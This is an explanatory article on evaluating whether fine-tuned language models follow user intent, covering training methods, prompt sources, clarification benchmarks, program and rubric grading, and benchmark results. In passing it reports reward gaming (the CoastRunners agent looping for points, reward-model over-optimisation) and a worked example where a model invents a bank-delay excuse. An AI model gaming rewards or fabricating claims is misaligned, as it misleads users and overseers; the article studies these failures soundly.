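# How to measure whether fine-tuned language models follow user intent

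## What it means for a model to follow a user's intent

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller amount of chosen material. Most fine-tuning aims to turn the text predictor into an assistant that people can ask for things in ordinary language. To check whether the assistant does what its users want, developers give it requests and grade its answers. To grade an answer, someone has to decide what the user wanted, which is harder than it sounds.

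Suppose a tenant types, "Write a message telling my landlord the rent will be ten days late, under 60 words." Checking the message against what she typed is easy, because it only has to say the rent will be ten days late and have fewer than 60 words. Presumably she also wants, though she didn't type it, a message she can send without editing, polite enough to keep the landlord on her side, with no made-up excuse that she would later have to defend. What she wants may still differ from what would be good for her. Her lease may allow a grace period that she has forgotten, in which case she might do best to send nothing. The landlord has interests too, and if the tenant had asked for an invented hospital stay, a model could have given her exactly what she wanted at his expense.

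*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws these distinctions in general terms. An AI system aligned with instructions does what the person tells it to do, one aligned with intentions does what the person means it to do, and one aligned with interests does what is objectively best for the person. A system can also be aligned with revealed preferences, which are those a person's behaviour shows (the tenant always picks the shorter draft), or with informed preferences, which are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, including the grace period. Finally, a system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

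Each of these targets has a known weakness. Following instructions literally can produce what someone asked for but not what they wanted, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. In Gabriel's modern example, an artificial agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. Behaviour is a poor guide to preferences because many different goals fit the same observed choices. Intentions are a better target than either, but people can intend harm or base their intentions on a mistake, so Gabriel thought there might be grounds to limit the role of intentions however well a system follows them. Interests are a flawed target because a person may have no right to what would benefit her, as in Gabriel's example of stealing.

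User intent is what the person wants from the model, including what the request implies but does not state. Instruction following is doing what the request literally says, which is only part of following intent. A constraint is a stated condition on the answer, such as the 60-word limit. Anyone can read the tenant's instruction, and people can argue about her interests without meeting her. Her intent is usually a matter of fact, but she is the one who knows it, and she rarely grades the answer.

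*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, states that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following". It divides what a user wants into immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and background standards that the user would not think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. A model can interpret a request too literally or too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, so offering only one is too literal. Rewriting an essay's content when the user asked for better flow is too liberal, because the user probably does not want new arguments. The document also lists the user's autonomy and wellbeing, though wellbeing is closer to the user's interests than to their intent.

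Some requests don't make the user's intent clear. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, so the company gives it defaults, which are best guesses about what to do when the user has expressed no preference. Askell and Carlsmith want the model to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. These policies complicate grading because a sensible default and a clarifying question can both be good responses to the same prompt.

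### How a pretrained model becomes an assistant

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, fits a model to one task, continuing documents. To such a model, a question is the opening of a document, and many things can plausibly follow it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. George W. Bush is the right answer, but hardly anyone who typed those words would have wanted the rest.

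Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect prompts, obtain a good answer to each, and train the model to produce similar answers, so that it learns to treat a question as something to answer. The training set for InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022, covered about 13,000 prompts, and contractors wrote many of the answers. According to Lambert, SFT mostly teaches format and provides the basis for instruction following.

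Example answers give little information about which of two acceptable answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds this information by having people compare answers. For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that predicted these rankings. Finally, the assistant answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the assistant close to its SFT version, since too much training on a reward model's scores leads to answers that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes.

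All these methods assume that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The tenant may struggle to write a tactful message but still see at once which of two drafts is better. The assumption can fail when the answer is just yes or no, because a judge has to know the right answer to mark it. Leike and colleagues point out that judging becomes easier than answering again if the answer has to include an explanation.

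Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of data, pairs of better and worse answers, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the assistant directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and presents it mainly as a simpler way to reach the same goal.

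In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces human judgement in scoring: it checks each answer, and the model earns a reward only if the answer passes. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*. They used it for mathematics, where the program compares the result with a known solution, and for precise instruction following, where it checks whether the answer meets the constraints. Such a program can count the words in the tenant's message but can't check whether the message will keep the landlord friendly.

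Developers now combine these methods. Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and Lambert describes current practice as a many-stage process in which RLHF is one component. Every stage trains on a substitute for the user's intent. SFT uses answers that people wrote, RLHF and DPO use people's choices between answers, and RLVR uses whatever a program can test. These substitutes also lose information. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. A rising score during training is therefore weak evidence that the model follows intent, so developers need to measure this separately.

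### The definition that made intent something to measure

Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, noted that researchers can track progress in Atari games by the score, but tasks such as answering emails or running a business have no score. The objective exists only in the mind of the user, who often understands it only implicitly. They therefore defined the problem as building agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", and proposed to learn those intentions from the user's feedback. They deliberately limited the problem to one agent and one user, and excluded the questions of whose preferences should count, how to combine the preferences of many people, and when an agent should disobey.

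Four years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, adopted this definition for InstructGPT and applied it to a product with many customers. They wanted the model to act in accordance with the user's explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or otherwise harmful output. To make this workable, they borrowed three criteria from Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The model should be helpful, meaning that it helps users solve their task; honest, meaning that it does not fabricate or mislead; and harmless to people and the environment.

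The borrowing changed the meaning somewhat. Askell and colleagues' fuller definition of helpfulness was always trying to do what is in people's best interests. They hoped a model would redirect ill-informed requests, for instance by suggesting another approach to someone who asks how to build a website in assembly language, a very low-level way of programming. That is closer to what Gabriel calls interest than to what he calls intention. They also considered, but left off their final list, a fourth criterion that is nearly a definition of following intent. They called it "handleable", meaning that the assistant responds to feedback and carries out instructions in the way people intended.

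The word "implicit" is also odd. Most users want the truth and do not want abuse, so for them these wishes are part of the intent. But some users want otherwise, and a standard that applies against a user's wishes is hard to call that user's intent. The InstructGPT definition seems to combine what the user wants with some things that developers require on behalf of everyone else. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the second part explicit by stating that there must be limits on what users can get an AI system to do to other people. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that their criteria are partly subjective, and that whoever deploys a model must take responsibility for how they define them.

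To test models against this definition, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors, whom they called labelers, to infer what the writer of each prompt intended and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The main measure of success was which answers the labelers preferred, and they clearly preferred InstructGPT's to GPT-3's. Honesty was harder to measure because it requires comparing what a model states with what it believes. The researchers couldn't read a model's beliefs, so they checked whether its statements were true. They also stopped asking labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

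Their most important caveat is that the labelers had not written the prompts, so they could misjudge what a user intended. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and fairly described their target as the "inferred user intention". The labelers also could not see where an answer would appear or who would read it. A labeler who reads the tenant's request does not know that the tenant's landlord is also her uncle, and may prefer a stiff, formal message that the tenant would never send. Adding labelers does not solve this, since they would all lack the same fact. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, also preferred InstructGPT. This showed that the result did not depend on the particular people in the first group, but it could not show that either group had read the users correctly.

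### The five parts of a measurement

A good answer may not show that a model understood the user's intent, even when the grader knows what the user wanted. Kunievsky and Evans (2026) note in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* that a model may answer well because it has recognized the user's purpose, or because the wording resembles something in its training data. A traveller hurrying to Terminal B could ask for the quickest route, for a shortcut, or for the gate of a particular flight, and a model may answer one wording well and another badly. How much we can learn from a score depends on how the evaluators built the whole measurement, which has five parts.

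1. A set of prompts, meaning the requests that the evaluators put to the model. The prompts may differ from what real users ask, so that success on them predicts little about success in use.
2. A record of what each user wanted, which may be the user's own account, a list of requirements or a labeler's reading of the prompt. The record may be wrong or incomplete, especially when a stranger has guessed at it.
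3. The model's answers. One answer per prompt may misrepresent a model whose answers vary from one attempt to the next.
4. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model. The grader may reward something other than a fit with the user's intent, such as length or a confident tone.
5. A rule for turning grades into a number, such as an average or the share of comparisons that a model wins. The rule may let many small successes hide a few serious failures.

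Mistakes early in this list are the hardest to correct. If the tenant wanted a friendly message but the record specifies a formal letter, a careful grader will mark down the friendly message every time. Collecting more answers or hiring more graders will make the score more precise but won't correct it.

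## Choosing the prompts and establishing what each user wanted

Ideally, evaluators would test a model on the requests its users will make. Since those aren't available yet, they take requests from past users, pay experts to write some, or have a language model generate them. Each source overrepresents some kinds of requests, and a model's average score depends on the mix.

### Where the prompts come from

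Logs of real use are the closest substitute. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers tried out earlier versions of the model, and none from customers' finished products, so the prompts over-represent experimenting. They still differed greatly from the academic test sets of 2022. About 57% called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. Researchers favoured those last two tasks for academic test sets because a program can score them.

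People also adapt their prompts to the model they are using. Ouyang and colleagues thought that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results barely changed, but the check is worth repeating whenever the prompts come from users of one of the models being compared.

Researchers without access to a company's logs can use two large public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people try out different models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) judged WildChat closer to real needs and found more edge cases and ill-defined tasks in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

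WildChat is not a fair sample of ChatGPT's users either. Nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), yet *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research showing that heavy users dominated WildChat more than a random sample of Microsoft's Copilot logs. Automated use also distorts the data. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that over 200,000 WildChat transcripts are of one peculiar kind, probably because somebody ran an online agent through the free service. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against such distortions in their own data by removing prompts that shared a long opening and taking at most 200 from any one user.

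Logs also go out of date. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), recent OpenAI traffic gave better predictions of how models behave in use than WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 did. WildChat was still good enough to show roughly which failures were more common.

Experts can write the kinds of prompts that are missing from usage logs. Customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI's labelers had to write the first ones themselves, basing some on uses that people had described when they applied for access. However, expert prompts over-represent whatever the evaluator asked for. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark (a standard test set) of deliberately complicated requests. Every single-turn prompt in it has at least six instructions, which doesn't show how often users write that way. Experts also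 write about problems they don't have, so a bad answer has no consequences for them.

Synthetic prompts go further in the same direction. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) took topics from Wikipedia, had a language model fill in an outline for each, and attached constraints to the sections. One of their 784 tasks is a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships with a history section in German that contains the word "tournament" at least three times. Hardly anybody needs that document, but they could vary the number of constraints while holding the topics and outlines fixed, which is impossible with logs, and they can easily generate new tasks. Their tasks overrepresent tidy, fully stated requests with parts that a grader can check one at a time.

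When the aim is to measure how well a model serves its users, recent logs from those users should count most. Expert and synthetic prompts are better for finding out why a model fails, or for testing rare but important situations.

### Keeping test material out of training

Customers often send nearly the same prompt many times, perhaps a template with a new product name each time. If a developer shuffles all the prompts and sets a tenth aside for testing, many test prompts will have near-copies in the training data, and the model can do well just by having learned those customers' habits. Ouyang and colleagues instead split their data by user ID, so no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets, and their results describe how the model performs for new customers.

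Splitting a dataset by user requires knowing who wrote each prompt. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier, as *RAW* (2026) points out, so nobody can split it this way. WildChat has a scrambled version of each user's internet address, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) warns that these addresses identify individuals much less reliably than the logins and cookies in Microsoft's logs. A person who uses WildChat at home and at work may have two addresses and so end up on both sides of the split.

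Splitting by user does not help with contamination, which happens when a public test set ends up in the training data. Developers can also cause a subtler form of contamination without copying any prompts, by training on the same kinds of constraints that a well-known test uses. IFEval, a 2023 set of 541 prompts, uses only 25 types of constraint, and Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *COMPLEXIF* that frontier models now score nearly perfectly on it. Its successor, IFBench, has new types and uses different ones for training and testing. Newly generated test tasks help with literal copying, but they help less if the training tasks come from the same generator. Goldstein and colleagues expected training on their generated tasks to raise scores on their own benchmark, and it did, so they also tested on AdvancedIF.

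### Four records of intent

Evaluations usually rely on a labeler's reading of the prompt to establish what the user wanted. This works for any logged prompt and captures what most people would mean by the words, but it misses facts that only the user knows, such as that the tenant's landlord is her uncle. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) suggests how far readers can be from what a writer meant. It compared the emotions that people said they had expressed in their own posts with the emotions that other people and language models identified in them. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labelers probably do better with requests, which are usually more explicit than feelings.

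Another approach is to have the person who writes the prompt also write the grading criteria. No one then has to guess what the writer wanted, and the criteria can include odd wishes that a stranger would never think of. However, they only cover wishes the writer can put into words, and a paid writer who has to fill a list may add some that no user would care about.

Users can also supply the record of what they wanted. Asking them directly interrupts them, so Liu and colleagues looked at what they wrote after the model answered. For example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" shows that the first answer lacked a y-axis label. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half contained feedback, most of it negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake with or without correcting it, or asked for something missing.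 Praise was rare and sometimes misleading, since some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M praised a model to encourage it to do something harmful.

Extracting this feedback automatically is difficult. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. More recent work sorts the messages more finely. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) separates new requests from repeated attempts at the old one, and *WildReward* (2026) grades satisfaction on five levels and drops messages that remain unclear. Neither method gets any feedback from a user who leaves without replying, such as a tenant who gets a stiff letter, closes the window and writes her own. A correction also isn't always evidence of a mistake, because a user who asks for axis labels may have wanted them only after she saw the plot.

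Finally, an evaluator can write the full specification first and derive the prompt from it. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) did this for VagueBench, the benchmark in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They started with over 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that were complete enough to work with. Two language models listed the goals and details in each query, and a third settled disagreements. Zhang and colleagues then removed some of this information from the queries, so the evaluator knows exactly what is missing. A request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became, in its vaguest form, "Help me work on this article". But someone who really types that may not have anything so definite in mind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may emerge or change during a conversation, while those in VagueBench stay fixed.

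### How Meta collected AdvancedIF

AdvancedIF, which Meta published in November 2025, has prompt writers write their own criteria. Its 1,645 dialogs come from experts at the data company Surge and fall into three categories. One category uses system prompts, which a developer places before a conversation to set rules for all of it.

| Category | Dialogs | Average turns | Average criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
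| Complicated single requests | 402 | 1.00 | 7.44 |
| Instructions carried through a conversation | 736 | 7.69 | 6.08 |
| Instructions in a system prompt | 507 | 11.21 | 9.81 |

For the longer dialogs, an annotator first talked with a language model that Meta provided, then wrote a last message with instructions. The same annotator wrote a rubric of up to 20 criteria for the final answer, and other people reviewed the rubric in several rounds. For example, one expert-written rubric from the project's training data requires the answer to recommend five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, order them by the time they take, and replace two trails from the previous answer. Having one person write both the request and the rubric reduced the risk of misinterpreting the request.

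He and colleagues then kept only the prompts on which the provided model failed to follow the instructions in the final turn. This makes the benchmark difficult, but it can also lower the provided model's score more than that of an equally good model. Suppose the experts write 100 prompts, and the provided model always succeeds on 40 of them, never succeeds on 20, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 40. Its success rate is 60%. The filter removes the 40 easy prompts and about 20 of the uncertain ones, which leaves about 40. When the provided model answers these again, it succeeds on about 10, or 25%. A second model that is just as good, but fails on unrelated prompts, still scores about 60% on them.

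In reality, models tend to fail on the same difficult prompts, so the second model's score would drop too and the gap would be smaller. Even so, a score on AdvancedIF doesn't estimate how often a model follows instructions in ordinary use. The provided model may rank lower than it should, and so may closely related models, since they are likely to share its mistakes. He et al. did not name the model, so readers can't tell which result to correct.

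They also avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions. This is reasonable for a test of instruction following, because a rubric requires a settled answer about what the prompt's author wanted. The prompts still include some unstated intent, for example in dialogs where the last message does not mention an earlier detail that a good answer depends on. But the test excludes every request that two sensible people could read differently, and therefore every case in which the model ought to ask for clarification. Such requests are not rare, since over half of the 5,000 real queries that Zhang and colleagues analysed lacked critical information.

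### When a clarifying question counts as success

A clarifying question takes the user's time, so it should count as a success only if the missing information would change the answer, the model can't find it any other way, and a wrong guess would be worse for the user than being asked. If the tenant asks for a message of under 60 words, the model can write one without asking, since she can reject it in seconds. If the model is going to send the message to her landlord itself, it should ask first.

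*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people rarely asked for clarification when the language was ambiguous, and that most of the ambiguity looked like deliberate brevity. When they did ask, they often acted first and then asked whether they had done the right thing. A grader that accepts only a question or only an answer can't credit a response that does both.

Still, models seem to ask for clarification too rarely. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the ambiguous ones reasonably well, often 60–80% of the time. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of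 the ambiguous questions. So a model that doesn't ask may well have been able to recognize the ambiguity. Another language model labeled the responses, and a single response could count as both an answer and a request for clarification.

VagueBench classifies a model's first response as either asking or answering. Asking is correct for the vague versions of a query and incorrect for the complete version. None of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked on more than 11% of the vague queries. The complete queries are essential for detecting unnecessary questions. A system prompt that encouraged questions raised Qwen3.5-27B's asking rate from 2% to 47% on the vaguest queries, but the model also asked on 43% of the complete ones. Zhang and colleagues' own training method brought these rates to 91% on the vaguest queries and 5% on the complete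 ones.

VagueBench has two further scores. The first counts the missing pieces of information that the model recovers per turn, but only in dialogs where it asked a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on this score for the vaguest queries, but it had asked questions on only 9 of the 250. The second score compares the final answer with the recorded goals and details. If P is the share of the answer's content that the record supports and R is the share of the record that the answer covers, the score is 2PR/(P + R), so both unfounded assumptions and omissions lower it. Without any special prompt or training, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete queries, 0.49 when only the goal was vague, and 0.38 on the vaguest queries. The small drop from 0.58 to 0.49 suggests that the model could often guess the goal, and in those cases it is doubtful whether answering straight away should count as a mistake.

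Other benchmarks judge clarifying questions by what they lead to. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed details from problems with known answers. For example, a problem about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain became one about "a patient" with chest pain. They scored whether the final answer was correct, whether the model had obtained every missing detail before it answered, and whether it kept asking after it had them all. The last score penalizes asking about everything. *iPrefBench* (2026) also distinguishes details the model could have found in the user's history, which it doesn't need to ask about, from details only the user can supply.

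In all these tests, a script or another language model usually answers the model's questions. In *ClarEval* (2026), which covers programming tasks, the script contains a prepared reply for each missing requirement. For example, if the model asks about order, the reply is to sort the list in descending order. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the simulated user helps only if the question matches the one that the evaluators had in mind, and otherwise returns "irrelevant". This makes the test repeatable, but a good question that the evaluators did not foresee gets no credit. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a variant in which the simulated user also judges whether the answer fits what it meant, so a model that guesses correctly can still succeed. Zhang and colleagues note that real users give partial answers, change the subject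 or refuse to elaborate, so results with a cooperative simulated user are probably an upper bound on performance with real users.

### Long conversations and standing instructions

In a long conversation, the user's wishes are spread over several messages, and some instructions may come from a developer's system prompt. Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF, published in November 2026, for this situation. It has 1,245 tasks with constraints that a program checks and 1,471 tasks with rubrics, 529 of which include a system prompt.

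1. A language model reduces a request from an existing benchmark to its bare topic.
2. The evaluators draw one to three constraints from IFBench's test set, and avoid combining any that leave no room for others.
3. A simulated user plans four to ten messages that ask only for content, so that they can't contradict the constraints.
4. A language model works each constraint into one of the messages. If this changes a number or a quoted phrase, a program discards the task.
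5. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 plays the assistant, while the simulated user adapts its later messages to the replies.
6. The same model writes up to eight final answers, and the task survives if at least one of them meets every constraint.

The record of intent is again a specification that came before the prompt, and it includes the assumption that a constraint holds until the conversation ends. In one task, the user wants a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted word. Two messages later, she adds that the last word of each sentence must begin the next. In her final message, she asks only for a more timeless and elegant version. Both rules should presumably still hold, because it is the same poem. If she had asked for an email instead, the assumption would be much weaker.

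Only the final answer is scored. The earlier replies are fixed text from the model that helped build the task, so every model faces the same conversation, but no model's own earlier mistakes can affect its final answer. Xu and colleagues found that models met constraints from the first message as often as those from recent messages, and that conversations with ten user messages were no harder than those with four. They caution that much longer conversations may differ, since another benchmark found that accuracy fell over 50 turns.

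For the rubric tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new conversations and criteria modelled on AdvancedIF prompts. One system prompt tells the model to play Pixel, a social media strategist whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and who should admit this when asked about later trends. The user then asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave confident advice about June 2024 and failed that criterion. The user might have been pleased with the answer, but it broke the developer's instructions, so scores on such tasks partly measure obedience to the developer.

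The eight attempts in the last step show that a task's constraints are compatible, but the task may still be hard. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so many tasks that the model usually fails will pass this step. Of 1,168 program-checked tasks that Xu and colleagues analysed, 421 were solved by none of the 14 models they tested, each of which had one attempt per task. The programs also check only the constraints, so a badly written poem could pass.

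This filter may favour the model that did the filtering, the opposite of what happens in AdvancedIF. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every rubric task at least once during construction, and it then came first on those tasks. It was also one of the three judges, but it came first under the other two as well, so leniency towards itself can't fully explain the result. Almost all the other models did better on the program-checked tasks generated by Claude Opus 4.6 than on those generated by GPT-5.4, by up to 12 points, so the choice of generator matters for them too. Evaluators who have to filter prompts should preferably use a model outside the comparison, and should always name it.

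## Checking requirements one by one, by program and by rubric

Once evaluators have a prompt and a record of what the user wanted, they can break the request into separate requirements and check whether the answer meets each one. Other people can then inspect the grade, because they can see which requirements the answer failed.

Suppose the tenant, Maya, now asks for more: "Write a message telling my landlord the rent will be ten days late. Keep it under 60 words, say I'll pay on 11 June, don't use exclamation marks, sign it 'Thanks, Maya' and keep it friendly." The model introduces the message with "Sure, here's a message you can send!" and then writes, "Hi Luis, my rent will be ten days late this month because my bank has delayed a transfer. I'll pay in full on 11 June. Sorry for the trouble. Thanks, Maya". The message gives a bank delay as the reason, although Maya never mentioned her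 bank.

### Program checks

A program check is code that decides whether an answer meets a constraint. IFEval uses only program checks, and so does IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint. Programs can check four of Maya's five requirements by counting the words, searching for "11 June", searching for exclamation marks, and comparing the end of the answer with "Thanks, Maya". A test that uses only program checks would leave out the fifth requirement, friendliness.

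The message meets all four constraints, but the model's opening line contains an exclamation mark. Under strict scoring, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so the answer fails the constraint against exclamation marks. Under loose scoring, the program also checks copies of the answer without the first line, without the last line, or without the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, and it counts a constraint as met if any copy passes. The copy without the first line has no exclamation mark, so the answer meets all four constraints.

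Whether strict or loose scoring is fairer depends on how the answer is used. If Maya copies the message out of a chat window, the opening line does no harm. If an app sends the whole answer to Luis, he will read that line too, so strict scoring is the right choice. Loose scoring can also pass answers that are wrong. A 61-word message with "Thanks, Maya" on its own line can pass because it has 59 words without that line, but the message Maya sends would still be too long.

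Evaluators also have to choose whether to count prompts or constraints. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose answers meet every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints, pooled across prompts, that the answers meet. Suppose a test has three prompts, Maya's and two others with two constraints each. Under either kind of scoring, the model meets both constraints on the second prompt and only one on the third.

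| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level accuracy | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Instruction-level accuracy | 6 of 8 (75%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |

The differences are smaller on IFBench, where prompts have at most two constraints, but they can still change a ranking. Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on IFBench and reported all four accuracies. On strict prompt-level accuracy, Gemma 4 12B scored 37.0% and Qwen3.5 27B scored 44.0%, but on loose instruction-level accuracy, Gemma scored 47.7% and Qwen scored 46.8%. With only 300 prompts, a score near 45% has a 95% confidence interval of about 5.6 points either way, so these results don't establish which model is better. A developer could still make either model look better by choosing which of the four accuracies to publish.

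A program gives the same answer the same verdict every time, but the verdict may not be sensible. ComplexIF's poem task required the last word of each sentence to begin the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence with "sea" and started the next with "Sea-light", and the program failed it, though a user who wanted the sentences to link up might have been satisfied. Xu and colleagues left out one IFBench constraint because its program fails any answer with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, even one used for bold text. When they updated their programs to match the latest IFBench code, the reference answers to three tasks stopped passing. An answer can also pass every check without doing what the user asked, so it is worth reading a sample of both passes and failures.

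### Grading the same answer by rubric

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt. An evaluator might turn Maya's request into seven questions and give them to an LLM judge, a language model used to grade answers. A careful judge would probably answer them as follows.

1. Does the message tell the landlord that the rent will be ten days late? Yes.
2. Does it have fewer than 60 words? Yes.
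3. Does it give 11 June as the payment date? Yes.
4. Is it free of exclamation marks? Yes.
5. Does it end with "Thanks, Maya"? Yes.
6. Is it friendly? Yes.
7. Does it avoid giving reasons that Maya did not supply? No.

The last question catches the invented bank delay, which is the main reason not to send the message and which all four programs missed. Maya did not ask for honesty about her bank, so somebody had to infer this criterion from her request. With only the first six questions, the answer would get full marks. Small differences in wording matter too. Question 4 is about "the message", and if it were about "the answer", the model's opening line would have counted too.

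The evaluator then has to turn the seven verdicts into one grade. The answer meets six of the seven criteria, so it scores 86% if the grade is the fraction met and zero if the grade is all-or-nothing.

In a real example, an expert found that one answer met six of the seven criteria in the Ozarks hiking rubric from He and colleagues. It failed the other because the trail names were bold when they should have been bold, italic and underlined. Either rule gives this answer the same score as Maya's message, because neither accounts for how much a failure matters. Most hikers would hardly notice the formatting, while Maya might have to defend a false excuse to her landlord.

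All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when any failure spoils the answer, for example when another program has to read the output in a fixed format or when nobody will check a message before it is sent. The fraction of criteria met is a better measure when the user can fix a fault in seconds. It is also more useful for developing a weak model, because a model that improves from meeting three of seven criteria to five still scores zero under all-or-nothing scoring. When only some criteria are essential, an evaluator can require all of those and average the rest, but choosing them takes some knowledge of which failures users would mind.

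Evaluators can calculate the fraction of criteria met in two ways. If they pool all criteria across a test, a prompt with 20 criteria counts ten times as much as a prompt with two. If they calculate the fraction for each prompt and then average the results, every prompt counts equally.

### Why longer rubrics lower the score

Under the all-or-nothing rule, scores fall quickly as rubrics get longer. If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it meets all *n* criteria with probability *pⁿ*. AdvancedIF's single requests average 7.44 criteria, so a model that meets each criterion 96% of the time would meet all of them only about 74% of the time (0.96^7.44).

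Failures aren't independent. Xu and colleagues took each model's success rate on tasks with one constraint and used the formula to predict its rate on tasks with two and three. Every model did better than predicted, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. They attribute this to some tasks making every constraint harder to meet, which concentrates the failures in those tasks. The same seems true of their rubric tasks, which have 6.8 criteria on average. The 14 models met 90.6% of the criteria, so the formula predicts that they would complete about half of the tasks, but they completed 64.5% on average.

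The length of the rubric still has a large effect on the all-or-nothing score. The models fully satisfied 75.7% of the tasks with one to three criteria and 28.3% of those with 15 to 20, while the share of individual criteria they met stayed between 84% and 93%. A low all-or-nothing score may come from a weak model or from a long rubric, so these scores are not comparable between benchmarks whose rubrics differ in length.

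### AdvancedIF's results

AdvancedIF uses the all-or-nothing rule. The judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, receives the conversation, the final answer and the rubric. It checks each criterion, then marks whether the answer satisfies all of them. In November 2025, He and colleagues reported these percentages of fully successful answers for models that have since been superseded.

| Model | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts | Average |
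|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

Reasoning before answering helped some models more than others. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 68.4 to 60.9 and GPT-5's from 77.9 to 75.5, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

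All five models did best on single requests, which He and colleagues took as evidence that instructions spread over several turns are harder to follow. Rubric length can't explain the lower scores on conversations, because those rubrics are shorter. It explains only a little of the gap for system prompts, whose rubrics average 9.81 criteria. If failures were independent, GPT-5's 86.9% on single requests would mean that it met about 98% of the criteria, and at that rate it would satisfy 83% of the system-prompt rubrics, but it satisfied only 72.8%. Some of the remaining gap could come from He and colleagues' prompt filter, which may have been harsher in some categories.

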